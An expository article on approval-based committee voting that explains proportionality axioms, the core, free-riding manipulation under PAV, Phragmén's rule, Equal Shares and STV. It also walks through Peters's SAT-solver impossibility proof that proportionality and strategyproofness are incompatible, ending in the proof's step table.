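# The conflict between proportionality and strategyproofness in committee voting

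## Approval ballots, proportional committees and what counts as manipulation

Committee voting, also known as multi-winner voting, is the election of a fixed number of candidates from a larger field. Familiar examples are elections to parliaments, faculty councils and boards of trustees, but the same mathematics applies to choosing films to recommend to a group, search results to show to users with different interests, and validators to run a blockchain. It seems desirable for such a procedure to be both proportional, meaning that a group of voters gets seats in line with its size, and strategyproof, meaning that no voter gains by misreporting their preferences. A procedure can have either property alone, but theorems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, show that no ordinary procedure based on approval ballots has both.

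An approval ballot is the set of candidates that a voter reports as acceptable. A profile lists the ballots of all n voters, and a committee rule turns a profile into a committee of exactly k candidates. Letters run together stand for a set, so ab can be the ballot of a voter who approves a and b, or the committee made up of a and b. Committees can tie, but a rule must return exactly one, so the theory assumes a tie-breaking order fixed in advance, such as alphabetical order.

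Approval ballots require less from voters than full rankings do, but they also carry less information. Lackner and Skowron (2022) point out in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* that a voter cannot indicate that two candidates would work well together, and that a missing approval may mean either dislike or indifference. This missing information matters for strategy because a ballot does not determine how the voter would compare two whole committees.

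### Three ways to score a committee

The most obvious rule is Approval Voting (AV), which elects the k candidates with the most approvals, but it can leave large minorities unrepresented. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters 2021, revised from a 2018 conference paper) gives an example with three seats and nine voters, of whom five approve a, b and c and four approve d. AV elects a, b and c, so four of the nine voters get no candidate they approve.

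At the other extreme, the Chamberlin–Courant rule maximises the number of voters who approve at least one committee member. Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) lies in between. A voter's first approved member adds 1 to the committee's score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, and the committee with the highest total wins. In the nine-voter election, PAV gives d a seat because abc scores 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 9.2, while abd scores 5 × (1 + 1/2) + 4 = 11.5.

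All three are Thiele rules, after the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele, who described the class in 1895. A Thiele rule fixes a weight for each voter's first, second and later approved members and elects the committee with the highest sum. Writing A(i) for voter i's ballot and W for a committee, the score is

score(W) = Σ w(|A(i) ∩ W|), summed over all voters i,

where w(x) is the sum of the first x weights. The weights are 1, 1, 1, … for AV, 1, 0, 0, … for Chamberlin–Courant and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … for PAV. An election from Lackner and Skowron's book pulls the three apart. There are three seats and 100 voters: 66 approve abc, 33 approve d, and one approves e.

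| Committee | AV score | PAV score | Chamberlin–Courant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | **198** | 121 | 66 |
| abd | 165 | **132** | 99 |
| ade | 100 | 100 | **100** |

Approval voting (AV) gives every seat to the majority. Chamberlin–Courant uses a third of the seats to represent a single voter, and proportional approval voting (PAV) divides the seats two to one, roughly matching the split among voters.

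On party-list profiles, PAV's weights reproduce the D'Hondt method, which many parliaments use to divide seats among parties. In a party-list profile, any two ballots are either identical or disjoint, so voters fall into separate parties. If a party with v voters already holds s seats, one more seat adds v/(s + 1) to the PAV score. The next seat therefore goes to the party with the highest v/(s + 1), as it does under D'Hondt. Lackner and Skowron report that, under certain regularity conditions, PAV is the only extension of D'Hondt to arbitrary approval ballots.

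### The quota and the requirements built on it

With n voters and k seats, each seat corresponds to n/k voters. This number is called the Hare quota, or simply the quota. Some authors prefer the slightly smaller Droop quota, n/(k + 1). In the nine-voter election above, the quota is 3, so the four supporters of d are more than enough for a seat.

Outside party-list profiles, groups overlap and it is less clear who deserves what. A natural first attempt is to require that whenever a group has at least ℓ quotas of voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates, each of its members approves at least ℓ members of the committee. The group must agree on candidates because the rule cannot elect anyone on behalf of a large group with nothing in common.

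No rule can guarantee this, even for ℓ = 1. Lackner and Skowron reproduce a counterexample with twelve voters, three seats and candidates a, b, c and d. Each candidate has two voters who approve only that candidate, and the remaining four voters approve ab, bc, cd and ad. Each candidate therefore has four supporters, exactly the quota. Satisfying the voters who approve only one candidate would require electing all four candidates to three seats.

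The requirements in actual use settle for less. From strong to weak, they are:

1. Extended justified representation: if a group has at least ℓ quotas of voters and its members share ℓ approved candidates, at least one of its members approves ℓ or more members of the committee.
2. Proportional justified representation: for the same groups, the committee contains at least ℓ candidates who each have the approval of someone in the group.
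3. Justified representation: in any group of at least n/k voters who share an approved candidate, someone approves an elected member.
4. Justified representation on party lists: the same, but only for party-list profiles. If at least n/k voters cast the identical ballot, the committee contains someone from that ballot.
5. Proportionality for single-candidate parties: if, in a party-list profile, at least n/k voters approve c and nobody else, then c is elected.

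Each requirement implies the one below it. If one voter in a group approves ℓ committee members, the group has the ℓ members that proportional justified representation requires. Justified representation is the special case ℓ = 1. The last two requirements only narrow the range of profiles to which the condition applies.

Extended justified representation requires that, in every group with a claim to ℓ seats, at least one voter approves ℓ or more committee members. This also protects other voters in the group, because the requirement applies to its subgroups. Without the satisfied voter, the group is still large enough to claim at least ℓ − 1 seats, so another voter in it must approve at least ℓ − 1 members. The same argument then applies to the remaining voters.

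The stronger requirements differ in which committees they allow. With three seats and three voters whose ballots are adef, bdef and cdef, the committee abc satisfies proportional justified representation because it contains three members whom at least one voter approves. But all three voters approve d, e and f, so the committee def would give each voter three approved members, while abc gives each only one. Extended justified representation rules out abc.

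Plain justified representation is weaker still, since it guarantees even a huge group only one seat. Suppose there are three seats and nine voters, and six voters approve a, b and c, two approve d, and one approves e. Chamberlin–Courant elects ade, which gives every voter an approved candidate, but the six voters get only one seat despite making up two full quotas. For this reason, Lackner and Skowron do not count justified representation as a proportionality requirement.

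The bottom two requirements hardly constrain a rule. For two seats and the profile (ab, ab, cd, cd), justified representation on party lists requires one member from each side, so the committee must be ac, ad, bc or bd. The requirement for single-candidate parties does not restrict the outcome for that profile, because no party in it has just one candidate. It does apply when three voters with ballots ab, c and d fill three seats. The quota is 1, so c and d must both win, and either a or b can take the last seat. It is hard to see how anyone who wants proportionality in any form could reject this requirement, because the members of each group it protects all agree, no outsider approves their candidate, and only that candidate can represent them.

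AV fails even here. With three seats and ballots abc, abc and d, it elects abc and leaves the third voter unrepresented, although a single voter is a full quota. Chamberlin–Courant satisfies plain justified representation and the weaker axioms on the list. PAV satisfies every axiom on the list.

Suppose PAV elected W, and some group of at least ℓ quotas of voters shared ℓ approved candidates, but no voter in the group approved ℓ members of W. Then at least one of the shared candidates, say c, is missing from W. Adding c would raise the score by at least 1/ℓ for each voter in the group, and the group has at least ℓn/k voters, so the total gain is at least n/k. The enlarged committee has k + 1 members, so one must be removed. If a voter approves x of them, removing any one of those x lowers the score by 1/x for that voter. Summed over all k + 1 possible removals, the losses are therefore at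 most 1 per voter and at most n overall. So there is some member whose removal lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1), which is less than n/k. Replacing that member with c gives a committee of k members with a higher score than W, so PAV would not have elected W.

### The core

All five requirements protect only groups whose members agree on particular candidates. The core, a notion from cooperative game theory, drops this condition. A group of voters blocks a committee W if there is a set T of candidates such that the group contains at least |T| quotas of voters and every member approves strictly more candidates in T than in W. A committee is in the core if no group blocks it, meaning that no group could use its proportional share of the seats to make all its members better off. The core implies extended justified representation, because a group denied that guarantee could block W by choosing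 its ℓ shared candidates as T.

PAV does not always select a committee in the core. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, give an example with eight seats and four voters, so a quota is half a voter. One voter approves abc, another approves abd, and the remaining two both approve the same six other candidates. The committee of a, b and those six ties for the highest PAV score. But the first two voters are half the electorate, so they can claim four seats. If they filled those seats with a, b, c and d, each would have three approved members instead of two. Extended justified representation does not help them, because they agree only on a and b, who are both already on the committee.

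For years, the central open question of the field was whether every profile has a committee in the core. Lackner and Skowron listed it as open in 2022. In September 2026, *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026) extended the known range from eight seats to nine, and Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, settled the question for elections with eight voters. Both papers still described the general question as unresolved. In a preprint from the same month, Becker and colleagues claim that a committee in the core always exists and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time, which avoids the exponential running time of an exhaustive search.

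Their proof uses imaginary payments. Each voter has a budget of 1, pays only for elected candidates they approve, and keeps the rest as a reserve, which must be at least as large as their largest single payment. No elected candidate collects more than a quota, and the supporters of any losing candidate together hold less than a quota in reserve. If such payments exist for a committee W, then W is in the core. To see why, suppose a group wants to replace W with T, and each member now pays their old payment for every candidate in T who already has a seat and their full reserve for every new candidate they approve. Since each member approves more candidates in T than in W, and no old payment exceeds the reserve, each member pays at least 1, so the group pays at least as much as it has voters. But no candidate in T collects more than a quota, and the new ones collect less, so the group has fewer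 than |T| quotas of voters and is too small to claim |T| seats.

The next step is to find a committee that admits such payments. If each voter with x approved committee members pays 1/(x + 1) to each of them and keeps 1/(x + 1), a PAV committee meets every condition except the cap on what a winner may collect. In the four-voter example, the first two voters each pay 1/3 to a, who collects 2/3, more than the quota of 1/2. Becker and colleagues replace the PAV score with one that rewards even payments but enforces the cap, and then use a version of the swap argument above.

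This result is new, but a hidden gap in the existence proof looks unlikely. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session, and the three authors report that they then checked and rewrote the argument themselves. More reassuringly, the existence theorem for the quota n/k has passed formal verification in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The authors claim this verification only for existence, not for the algorithm.

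If the theorem stands, a very strong form of proportional representation is always attainable, provided that voters submit honest ballots. The remaining obstacle is incentives, because the core and the five weaker requirements concern the ballots that voters submit, and a rule that represents those ballots perfectly may still give voters a reason to submit different ones.

### Which gains and which misreports count

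A voter manipulates a rule by submitting an untruthful ballot and getting a committee they prefer to the one an honest ballot would have produced. A precise definition must specify which untruthful ballots to consider. It must also specify when a voter prefers one committee to another, because the ballot alone does not reveal this.

The simplest assumption is that a voter wants as many approved candidates on the committee as possible. A rule is cardinality-strategyproof if no voter can ever increase that number by misreporting. Formally, let W be the committee when voter i submits the honest ballot A(i), and W′ the committee when voter i submits any other ballot and everyone else's ballot is unchanged. Then |W′ ∩ A(i)| must never exceed |W ∩ A(i)|. Peters notes that, with a fixed committee size, it makes no difference if voters also care about keeping disapproved candidates out, because every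 additional approved member takes the place of a disapproved one.

Counting approved members assumes that a voter likes them all equally. But someone who approves abc might rather see a elected alone than b and c together. Such a voter would surely prefer to keep every approved member they already have and gain another. Superset-strategyproofness (Lackner and Skowron's term is inclusion-strategyproofness) forbids only gains of this kind, so W′ ∩ A(i) must never be a strict superset of W ∩ A(i). In the example, a move from a to ab counts as a successful manipulation, but a move from a to bc does not.

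Peters weakens the condition further by limiting how voters can misreport. In his official definition, a voter may only drop candidates from their true ballot, and they still gain only if the elected candidates they truly approve are a strict superset of the approved candidates elected when they vote truthfully.

Cardinality-strategyproofness implies superset-strategyproofness, since a strict superset always has more elements. Superset-strategyproofness in turn implies the version restricted to subsets of the true ballot, since a rule that resists every misreport resists those in particular. A positive result is therefore most useful when it establishes the strong notion, and an impossibility when it rules out the weak one. Peters shows that for committees of three or more, even his weakest notion is incompatible with the requirement for single-candidate parties, given a mild efficiency condition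 and a number of voters divisible by k.

AV is strategyproof in the strongest of these senses, because misreporting can only take votes from candidates the voter wants elected or give votes to candidates the voter doesn't want. Of the thirteen rules that Lackner and Skowron compare, AV is the only one they found to be strategyproof in either the cardinality or the superset sense. They add that even AV gives voters reasons to vote tactically if they like some approved candidates better than others, a preference their ballots can't express.

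According to Peters, a voter never gains under PAV by adding candidates to their true ballot. Voters can gain by leaving candidates off, especially popular ones who will win anyway, a tactic known as free-riding.

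## How a voter gains by hiding an approval

Peters illustrates free-riding with a three-seat election in which three voters approve abc and two approve abd. All five approve a and b, so c and d compete for the third seat. With honest ballots, PAV elects abc. If one of the two abd voters reports only d, PAV elects abd, and that voter gets three members they actually approve of instead of two.

| Committee | PAV score, honest ballots | PAV score, one abd voter reports d |
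|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 × 11/6 + 2 × 3/2 = **8.5** | 3 × 11/6 + 3/2 + 0 = 7.0 |
| abd | 3 × 3/2 + 2 × 11/6 ≈ 8.17 | 3 × 3/2 + 11/6 + 1 ≈ **7.33** |
| acd or bcd | 5 × 3/2 = 7.5 | 4 × 3/2 + 1 = 7.0 |

The lie changes the winner of the third seat from c to d. With a and b on the committee, an honest voter already has two approved members, so a third adds only 1/3. The three supporters of c therefore contribute 1 in total, and the two supporters of d contribute 2/3. After the lie, the manipulator's ballot includes neither a nor b, so electing d adds a full point for that voter, and d's total rises to 4/3. Hiding only one of the two sure winners would not be enough, because d's total would be 1/3 + 1/2, or 5/6, which is still less than c's.

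Each of the three abc voters loses an approved member as a result. The other abd voter gains as much as the manipulator without lying. If that voter lied too, the committees abd, acd and bcd would tie at 6.5, and only the alphabetical tie-breaking order would keep both a and b on the committee.

### The same lie when voters pay for candidates

A voter can also gain by hiding an approval under proportional rules that don't maximise a score, such as Phragmén's sequential rule. As Lackner and Skowron describe it, voters start with no money and all earn it at the same constant rate. Each candidate costs 1. As soon as a candidate's supporters together hold 1, they buy that candidate a seat and their balances return to zero, while everyone else keeps their savings. This continues until the committee is full.

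In Peters's election with honest ballots, the five voters buy a at time 0.2 and b at time 0.4, which leaves them with no money. The three supporters of c then need another third of a unit of time and can buy it at about 0.73. The two supporters of d would have to wait until 0.9, so c gets the last seat.

Now suppose the last voter reports only d. The other four voters pay for a at time 0.25 and b at time 0.5, which leaves them with no money, while the last voter has saved 0.5. The two supporters of d reach the price at time 0.75, when the last voter holds 0.75 and the other supporter holds 0.25. The supporters of c would need until about 0.83, so d wins.

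The Method of Equal Shares, a more recent relative of Phragmén's rule, gives each voter a full budget of k/n at the start, where k is the number of seats and n the number of voters. A candidate again costs 1, which its supporters split as evenly as their remaining budgets allow. In each round, the rule selects the affordable candidate for whom the largest individual payment is smallest. If the money runs out before the committee is full, a second phase must fill the remaining seats. Lackner and Skowron recommend letting voters earn more money in this phase, as under Phragmén's rule.

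Each voter in the example starts with 0.6. If everyone votes honestly, each voter pays 0.2 for a and 0.2 for b and has 0.2 left. Neither c nor d is affordable yet, but c's supporters reach the price after earning for about 0.13 units of time, while d's supporters would need 0.3. If the last voter hides their approval of a and b, the other four each pay 0.25 for a and 0.25 for b and have 0.1 left, while the last voter still has 0.6. The supporters of d then reach the price first, after 0.15 units of time, because c's supporters would need about 0.23.

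The second phase decides the outcome here, but the incentive to hide an approval exists without it. Suppose there are two seats and the ballots are *ab*, *a*, *a* and *b*, so each voter starts with 0.5. If everyone votes honestly, the three supporters of *a* pay 1/3 each. The first voter then has 1/6 left, which is too little to buy *b* even with the last voter's 0.5. If the first voter reports only *b*, the two remaining supporters of *a* spend their whole budgets on *a*, and the first and last voters can afford *b*. If the rule leaves unaffordable seats empty, the first voter therefore gets two approved members instead of one.

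### Why proportional rules reward hidden approvals

Under all three rules, a voter who already has approved candidates on the committee has less influence over the next seat. PAV reduces the weight of each further approved member, and the other two rules make supporters spend money they could have used later. This loss of influence stops a majority from taking every seat. But a rule can only measure representation by the reported ballots, and a voter who hides a and b submits the same ballot as someone who really likes only d. If other voters elect a and b anyway, the voter who hid them still benefits from their election without losing influence over the next seat.

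AV has no such discount, so hiding a and b cannot help d. Chamberlin–Courant applies the discount in full, counting only a voter's first approved member. Lackner and Skowron's counterexample for this rule has two seats and the ballots ab, a, a, a and c. Honest voting elects ac, which represents all five voters. If the first voter reports only b, ab and ac each represent four voters on the reported ballots, and alphabetical tie-breaking elects ab. The first voter now has two approved members, and the supporter of c has none. The manipulator also cuts a longer ballot down to a single name in their counterexamples for PAV, Phragmén's sequential rule and Equal Shares.

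### Adding approvals under PAV

A voter who adds false approvals usually looks better represented than they are. Peters gives no proof for the claim that adding false approvals never helps the voter under PAV, and the claim is not quite true.

Suppose honest voting elects W, which contains x of a voter's approved candidates, but the voter would prefer W′, which contains a larger number x′. Now the voter falsely adds d to the ballot. If both committees contain d, the score of W rises by 1/(x + 1) and that of W′ by only 1/(x′ + 1), so W′ falls further behind. If neither contains d, neither score changes, and if only W contains d, only its score rises. The lie can therefore help W′ overtake W only if W′ contains d and W does not. By the same reasoning, a voter who adds several false approvals can gain only if W′ contains more of the falsely approved candidates than W does.

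A voter can also gain under PAV by adding an approval, though examples take some effort to construct. Suppose fourteen voters are filling three seats. One approves only c, two approve each of the pairs ac, ad, bc and bd, one approves abe, one approves ae, and three approve only e. If everyone votes honestly, a, b and e win with a PAV score of about 14.33, compared with 14 for c, d and e, so the voter who approves only c has no approved candidate on the committee. If that voter reports cd instead, the score of c, d and e rises to 14.5 and that committee wins.

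The false approval works because c and d complement each other. Together they give each of the eight voters with two-candidate ballots from the first group exactly one approved member, so c's best chance of election is alongside d. The manipulator therefore has to help elect d, whom they do not approve, to get c elected. Hiding an approval does not require this. The exception does not affect Peters's impossibility theorem, which relies only on manipulations that drop approvals.

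### Free-riding with ranked ballots

Researchers first described free-riding in the single transferable vote (STV), before the theory of approval-based committees was developed. In STV, voters rank candidates, and a candidate needs a quota of votes to win. When a candidate gets more than the quota, the ballots move on to the next choices at a reduced value, so that only the surplus transfers. When nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and that candidate's ballots move on at their current value.

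Aanund Hylland explained the resulting incentive in 1992, in a passage that Markus Schulze quotes in his article "Free riding" in *Voting matters* (2004), a journal about STV. Suppose a voter's first choice, a, is certain to win, but the second choice, b, may not win. Ranking a first uses up part of the ballot's value before it reaches b, whereas leaving a out gives b a full vote. Peters's abd voter does the same thing with approvals, so Peters calls the tactic Hylland free-riding.

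Douglas Woodall described a variant of this strategy in 1983. In many versions of STV, ballots skip candidates who already have a seat. A voter can therefore rank a hopeless candidate first, ahead of candidates a and b. If a wins a seat without this ballot's help before the hopeless candidate is eliminated, the whole vote then passes to b.

*Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (Lieberman and Jones, 2026) gives an example with eight voters, two seats and a quota of 3. The first voter ranks a, b, d and the second ranks a, b. Three voters list only a, one lists only b, and two list only c. Candidate a wins a seat with five votes, two more than the quota, so each of those ballots keeps 2/5 of its value. Two of them transfer to b, raising b's total from 1 to 1.8, but c has 2 and wins the second seat.

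If the first voter instead ranks d, a, b, then a wins with four votes and each of those ballots transfers only 1/4, which brings b to 1.25. When d is eliminated, the first voter's entire vote skips a and goes to b, who beats c by 2.25 to 2. Hylland's method, in which the first voter leaves a off and ranks b first, also gives b 2.25.

It is much harder to say how many people vote this way. One suggestive case appears in *Free Riding and Vote Management under Proportional Representation* (Schulze, 2011), a longer draft that also covers the version coordinated by parties. In the 1919 election for the seven-member city council of Kalamazoo, the incumbent Albert Todd received 3.4% of first choices and came eleventh in the first count, but won the last seat on later choices. A contemporary observer thought that most voters had taken his re-election for granted and given their first choices to candidates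 who seemed to need them more, which would mean they nearly lost a councillor they wanted.

Schulze looked for more direct evidence in ballots from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where voters could write in names. An obscure write-in is the ideal hopeless candidate for Woodall's tactic, so Schulze counted the voters who ranked a write-in first and at least two other candidates below. In eight city council and school committee elections between 1999 and 2005, he found between 6 and 24 such voters per election, out of roughly 15,000 to 20,000. Free-riders would have ranked the early winners second unusually often, but these voters did not. He concluded that there was no evidence of Woodall free-riding.

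This is a convincing negative result for voters who use write-ins in this way, but it provides little evidence about Hylland's simpler tactic. Schulze acknowledges that ballot data alone cannot distinguish a voter who omits a popular candidate strategically from one who dislikes that candidate. He sees signs of Hylland free-riding in Canadian cities that once used STV, where almost all first choices went to similarly strong candidates who numbered only one more than the seats. Annual citywide elections gave voters there precise information about each candidate's support. But the same pattern could appear if few other serious candidates ran.

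Besides letting the wrong person win a seat, strategic voting makes ballots a less reliable guide to the opinions that a proportional rule tries to represent. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) points out that once voters understand the loophole, the order in which they rank strong candidates reveals only their strategic skill and their information about other voters.

### Six tests for ranked rules

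Lieberman and Jones compare ranked rules by the specific strategies that can work under each. Four of their six axioms require that adding candidates at the bottom of a ballot, or reordering its lower places, neither harm nor help the candidates ranked higher. The fifth, called no skipped payment, targets Woodall's tactic. It requires a voter whose ballot contributes to one candidate to contribute also to every winner they ranked higher. The sixth concerns whether a voter can gain by swapping their favourite with another candidate.

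They apply these tests to ordinary STV and to Meek STV, a version in which winners continue to take a share of each ballot that reaches them. They also test four rules that assign points or representatives:

- Bloc gives a point to each of a voter's top k candidates.
- The k-Borda rule gives more points for higher ranks and elects the k candidates with the most points.
- The ranked version of Chamberlin–Courant counts only the points of each voter's favourite committee member.
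- Monroe's rule also assigns each voter one representative, but every committee member must represent the same number of voters.

For the last three, the results can depend on how the count treats unranked candidates. A "pessimistic" count gives them no points, and an "optimistic" count treats each one as if the voter had ranked it in the next free place.

| Property | STV | Meek STV | k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant | Bloc | Monroe |
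|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding lower choices never harms a higher one | yes | yes | optimistic only | no | no |
| Reordering lower choices never harms a higher one | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Adding lower choices never helps a higher one | yes | yes | pessimistic only | yes | no |
| Reordering lower choices never helps a higher one | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| No skipped payment | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
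| No gain from demoting a favourite | no | no | no | no | no |

Both forms of STV do well on the first four tests because a ballot moves to a lower choice only after every higher choice has been elected or eliminated, so changing the lower choices cannot affect the higher ones. The authors conclude that STV variants are relatively resistant to strategic voting and that Monroe's rule is susceptible to a wide range of strategies. Bloc's failures, by contrast, all depend on ties.

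Monroe's weakness is closely related to free-riding. In one example, four voters elect two candidates, and three of the four rank a first. Since a can represent only two voters, one of the three must be represented by someone else. The first voter's true order is a, b, c, d, and honest ballots elect a and c by 11 points to 10 over a and b. If the first voter moves b to the top, the totals reverse. The other two voters who rank a first are enough to secure a's seat, so the first voter gets their two favourite candidates on the committee.

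STV's good record needs some qualification because none of the six axioms directly tests whether a voter gains by leaving a sure winner off the ballot. The last axiom comes closest, and every rule fails it. In the counterexample for Meek STV, 31 voters fill two seats and a is certain to win. When the first voter honestly ranks a ahead of b, b ends up with about 9.4 votes, just short of the quota of 9.7, and c takes the second seat. When the voter swaps a and b, the quota rises to 10.04, but b gets about 10.09 votes and wins. Meek's repair stops ballots from skipping a winner, but a voter can still save most of a vote by letting others elect that winner first.

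## The 2018 theorem and its proof

Every ranked rule in this comparison sometimes lets a voter gain by demoting a favourite. This is unsurprising, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voters can manipulate every non-trivial rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots. Approval ballots are more promising, because AV is strategyproof and PAV is proportional. A third rule might have both properties. It would not have to resemble AV or PAV, and could even be an arbitrary table that lists a committee for every profile.

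Peters ruled this out for a wide range of elections. In its corrected form, his theorem covers elections with at least three seats, at least one more candidate than seats, and a number of voters divisible by the number of seats. Writing m for the number of candidates, this means that k ≥ 3, m ≥ k + 1 and k divides n. For these values, no rule that always returns a single committee satisfies all three of the following axioms:

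1. Weak efficiency: if at least k candidates have an approval from someone, then no candidate without any approvals wins a seat.
2. Proportionality for single-candidate parties: if, in a party-list profile, at least n/k voters approve c and nobody else, then c wins a seat.
3. Strategyproofness against dropped approvals: a voter who leaves approved candidates off the ballot never keeps all the approved members they would have had and gains another.

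Each axiom is very weak. Weak efficiency only stops a rule from filling seats with candidates nobody approves while approved ones are available, and both AV and PAV satisfy it. The proportionality axiom does not protect parties with two or more candidates. Suppose there are three seats, six voters approve abc, and three approve def. A rule could elect def, giving the smaller party every seat, without violating the proportionality axiom.

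The strategyproofness axiom is just as weak, since it allows a voter to gain by approving candidates they do not truly approve of, and allows any gain that involves losing a committee member they do approve of. The theorem does not assume that a rule treats all voters or all candidates alike, so the conflict remains even if a rule gives some voters more influence than others.

Because the proportionality axiom applies only to party-list profiles, Peters reads the theorem as a result about dividing seats among parties. On this reading, no reasonable method of dividing seats can be extended to overlapping ballots without giving some voter a reason to leave off a candidate they approve of. Peters notes that the theorem still holds if proportionality is weakened to a diversity requirement that each party gets at least one seat whenever the voters form at most k separate parties. Chamberlin–Courant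 meets this requirement, so the theorem also explains why it is manipulable.

### Turning the axioms into a logic problem

Peters started with a small election with three voters, three seats and four candidates, and used a computer to show that no suitable rule exists for it. If a voter may approve any set of candidates, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible ballots and 16³ = 4,096 profiles. There are four possible committees, since each leaves out one candidate. A rule picks one committee for every profile, so there are 4⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible rules. That number has almost 2,500 digits, so no computer could try the rules one by one.

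A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true, does not have to. Peters introduced a variable for each pair of a profile P and a committee W, which is true if the rule elects W at P. He then wrote a formula made up of many short conditions, known as clauses:

- For every profile, the rule elects at least one committee.
- For every profile and every pair of different committees, the rule does not elect both.
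- For every honest profile, every voter and every shorter ballot that the voter could submit, the rule does not elect a pair of committees that would make the shorter ballot a successful manipulation.

Peters left out the variables for committees that would violate proportionality, so it needs no clauses of its own. The strategyproofness clauses are by far the most numerous. For example, if the honest ballots are ab, ac and d, the second voter could drop a and turn the profile into (ab, c, d). One clause forbids the rule from electing abd at the first profile and acd at the second, because the second voter would go from having only a to having both a and c. Even an election this small has up to about 130,000 such clauses.

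A set of true and false values that satisfies every clause is a lookup table for a committee rule with the desired properties. If the solver proves that no such set exists, then there is no such rule. The solver proved this for three voters, three seats and four candidates.

A bare answer like this gives a reader little to check. SAT solvers can also output a record of their reasoning, but it can be enormous. Peters mentions a 13-gigabyte proof of a special case of the Erdős discrepancy conjecture, which concerns sequences of +1 and −1, and another mathematical proof of 200 terabytes.

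He therefore used a technique from Brandt and Geist's *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, a 2016 paper on voting rules that can return ties. The technique extracts a minimal unsatisfiable set, which is a set of clauses that cannot all be true together but can be if any one of them is removed. Suppose a formula consists of the clauses "x or y", "not x", "not y" and "x or z". The first three cannot all be true, but any two of them can, so they form a minimal unsatisfiable set. The fourth is not in the set because the contradiction does not depend on it.

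In a voting problem, this particular proof fails if any clause in such a set is removed. The sets are often small enough to read, involving at most a few dozen profiles. Peters attributes their small size to the axioms being local, since proportionality restricts the outcome at a single profile and strategyproofness connects only two profiles at a time.

In *Analysing Irresolute Multiwinner Voting Rules with Approval Ballots via SAT Solving*, Kluiving, de Vries and colleagues studied an election of the same size but allowed ties, which makes strategyproofness much harder to write in logic. Their formula has almost 11 million clauses. Their script took about 20 minutes to generate it on a mid-range laptop, and the solver then took less than ten seconds to find that no rule satisfies it. The first minimal unsatisfiable set contained 120 clauses about 16 profiles. When they replaced the proportionality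 axiom with a slightly stronger version, which they had proved by hand to follow from the other assumptions, the set shrank to 14 clauses about three profiles.

The technique sometimes produces a proof that people cannot reasonably check. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Eberl and Lederer (2026) extracted a readable proof that is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness more than 3,000 times, so they also verified their result in Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step. Peters's proof for the small election, which he simplified considerably by hand, is less than a page long.

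### A lemma that extends proportionality

The proportionality axiom applies only if the ballots form separate parties, but the proof also needs profiles in which ballots overlap. A lemma handles such profiles when there is exactly one more candidate than seats. It shows that a candidate c wins a seat if at least n/k voters approve only c and no other voter approves c, even if the other ballots overlap.

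With three seats and the ballots ab, ac and d, the proportionality axiom does not apply, because the first two ballots overlap without being identical. It does apply to the ballots abc, abc and d, where the third voter alone makes up a full quota. The rule must therefore elect d, so it cannot elect the committee abc.

Now suppose the first voter changes from abc to ab. If the rule then elected abc, a voter who truly approves abc could gain a third approved member by dropping c. Strategyproofness rules this out, so the rule still does not elect abc. The same argument applies when the second voter changes from abc to ac. The ballots are now ab, ac and d. Every committee other than abc contains d, so d has a seat.

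The general proof works the same way. It begins with a profile in which everyone outside c's group approves all candidates except c, so proportionality guarantees c a seat. Those voters then switch one at a time to their ballots in the profile of interest. Each voter only drops approvals, so strategyproofness prevents the rule from electing the one committee without c after any switch.

### The contradiction for three voters

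Suppose a rule for three voters, three seats and four candidates satisfies proportionality and strategyproofness. The quota is one voter. If the ballots are ab, c and d, then c and d must win, and the third seat goes to a or b. Assume the rule elects acd. If it elects bcd instead, the same proof works with a and b swapped.

Now let the second voter approve a as well as c, so that the ballots are ab, ac and d. By the lemma, d must get a seat. If the rule elected abd or bcd, the committee would include only one member the second voter approves. The voter could then drop a from the ballot, which would restore the starting profile and elect both a and c. A strategyproof rule must therefore elect acd again.

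The first voter now approves a and b but has only a on the committee. Suppose this voter hides a and reports only b. The ballots become b, ac and d, so the rule must elect b and d. If it also elected a, the first voter would have gained b by hiding a, which is the same free-riding that works against PAV. To prevent this, the rule must leave out a and elect bcd.

The rest of the proof repeats these two steps. In the table, the whole-numbered profiles are party-list profiles, so proportionality determines two of the three seats. The profiles between them have overlapping ballots, and the lemma determines one seat.

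| Step | Ballots | Guaranteed seats | Committee | Why the rule cannot elect another committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab, c, d | c, d | **acd** | Starting assumption |
| 1.5 | ab, ac, d | d | **acd** | Voter 2 could drop a and get both a and c |
| 2 | b, ac, d | b, d | **bcd** | If abd won, voter 1 would have gained b by dropping a |
| 2.5 | b, ac, cd | b | **bcd** | Voter 3 could drop c and get both c and d |
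| 3 | b, a, cd | a, b | **abd** | If abc won, voter 2 would have gained a by dropping c |
| 3.5 | b, ad, cd | b | **abd** | Voter 2 could drop d and get both a and d |
| 4 | b, ad, c | b, c | **abc** | If bcd won, voter 3 would have gained c by dropping d |
| 4.5 | b, ad, ac | b | **abc** | Voter 3 could drop a and get both a and c |
| 5 | b, d, ac | b, d | **bcd** | If abd won, voter 2 would have gained d by dropping a |
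| 5.5 | b, cd, ac | b | **bcd** | Voter 2 could drop c and get both c and d |
| 6 | b, cd, a | a, b | **abd** | If abc won, voter 3 would have gained a by dropping c |
| 6.5 | b, cd, ad | b | **abd** | Voter 3 could drop d and get both a and d |
| 7 | b, c, ad | b, c | **abc** | If bcd won, voter 2 would have gained c by dropping d |
| 7.5 | ab, c, ad | c | **abc** | Voter 1 could drop a and get both a and b |

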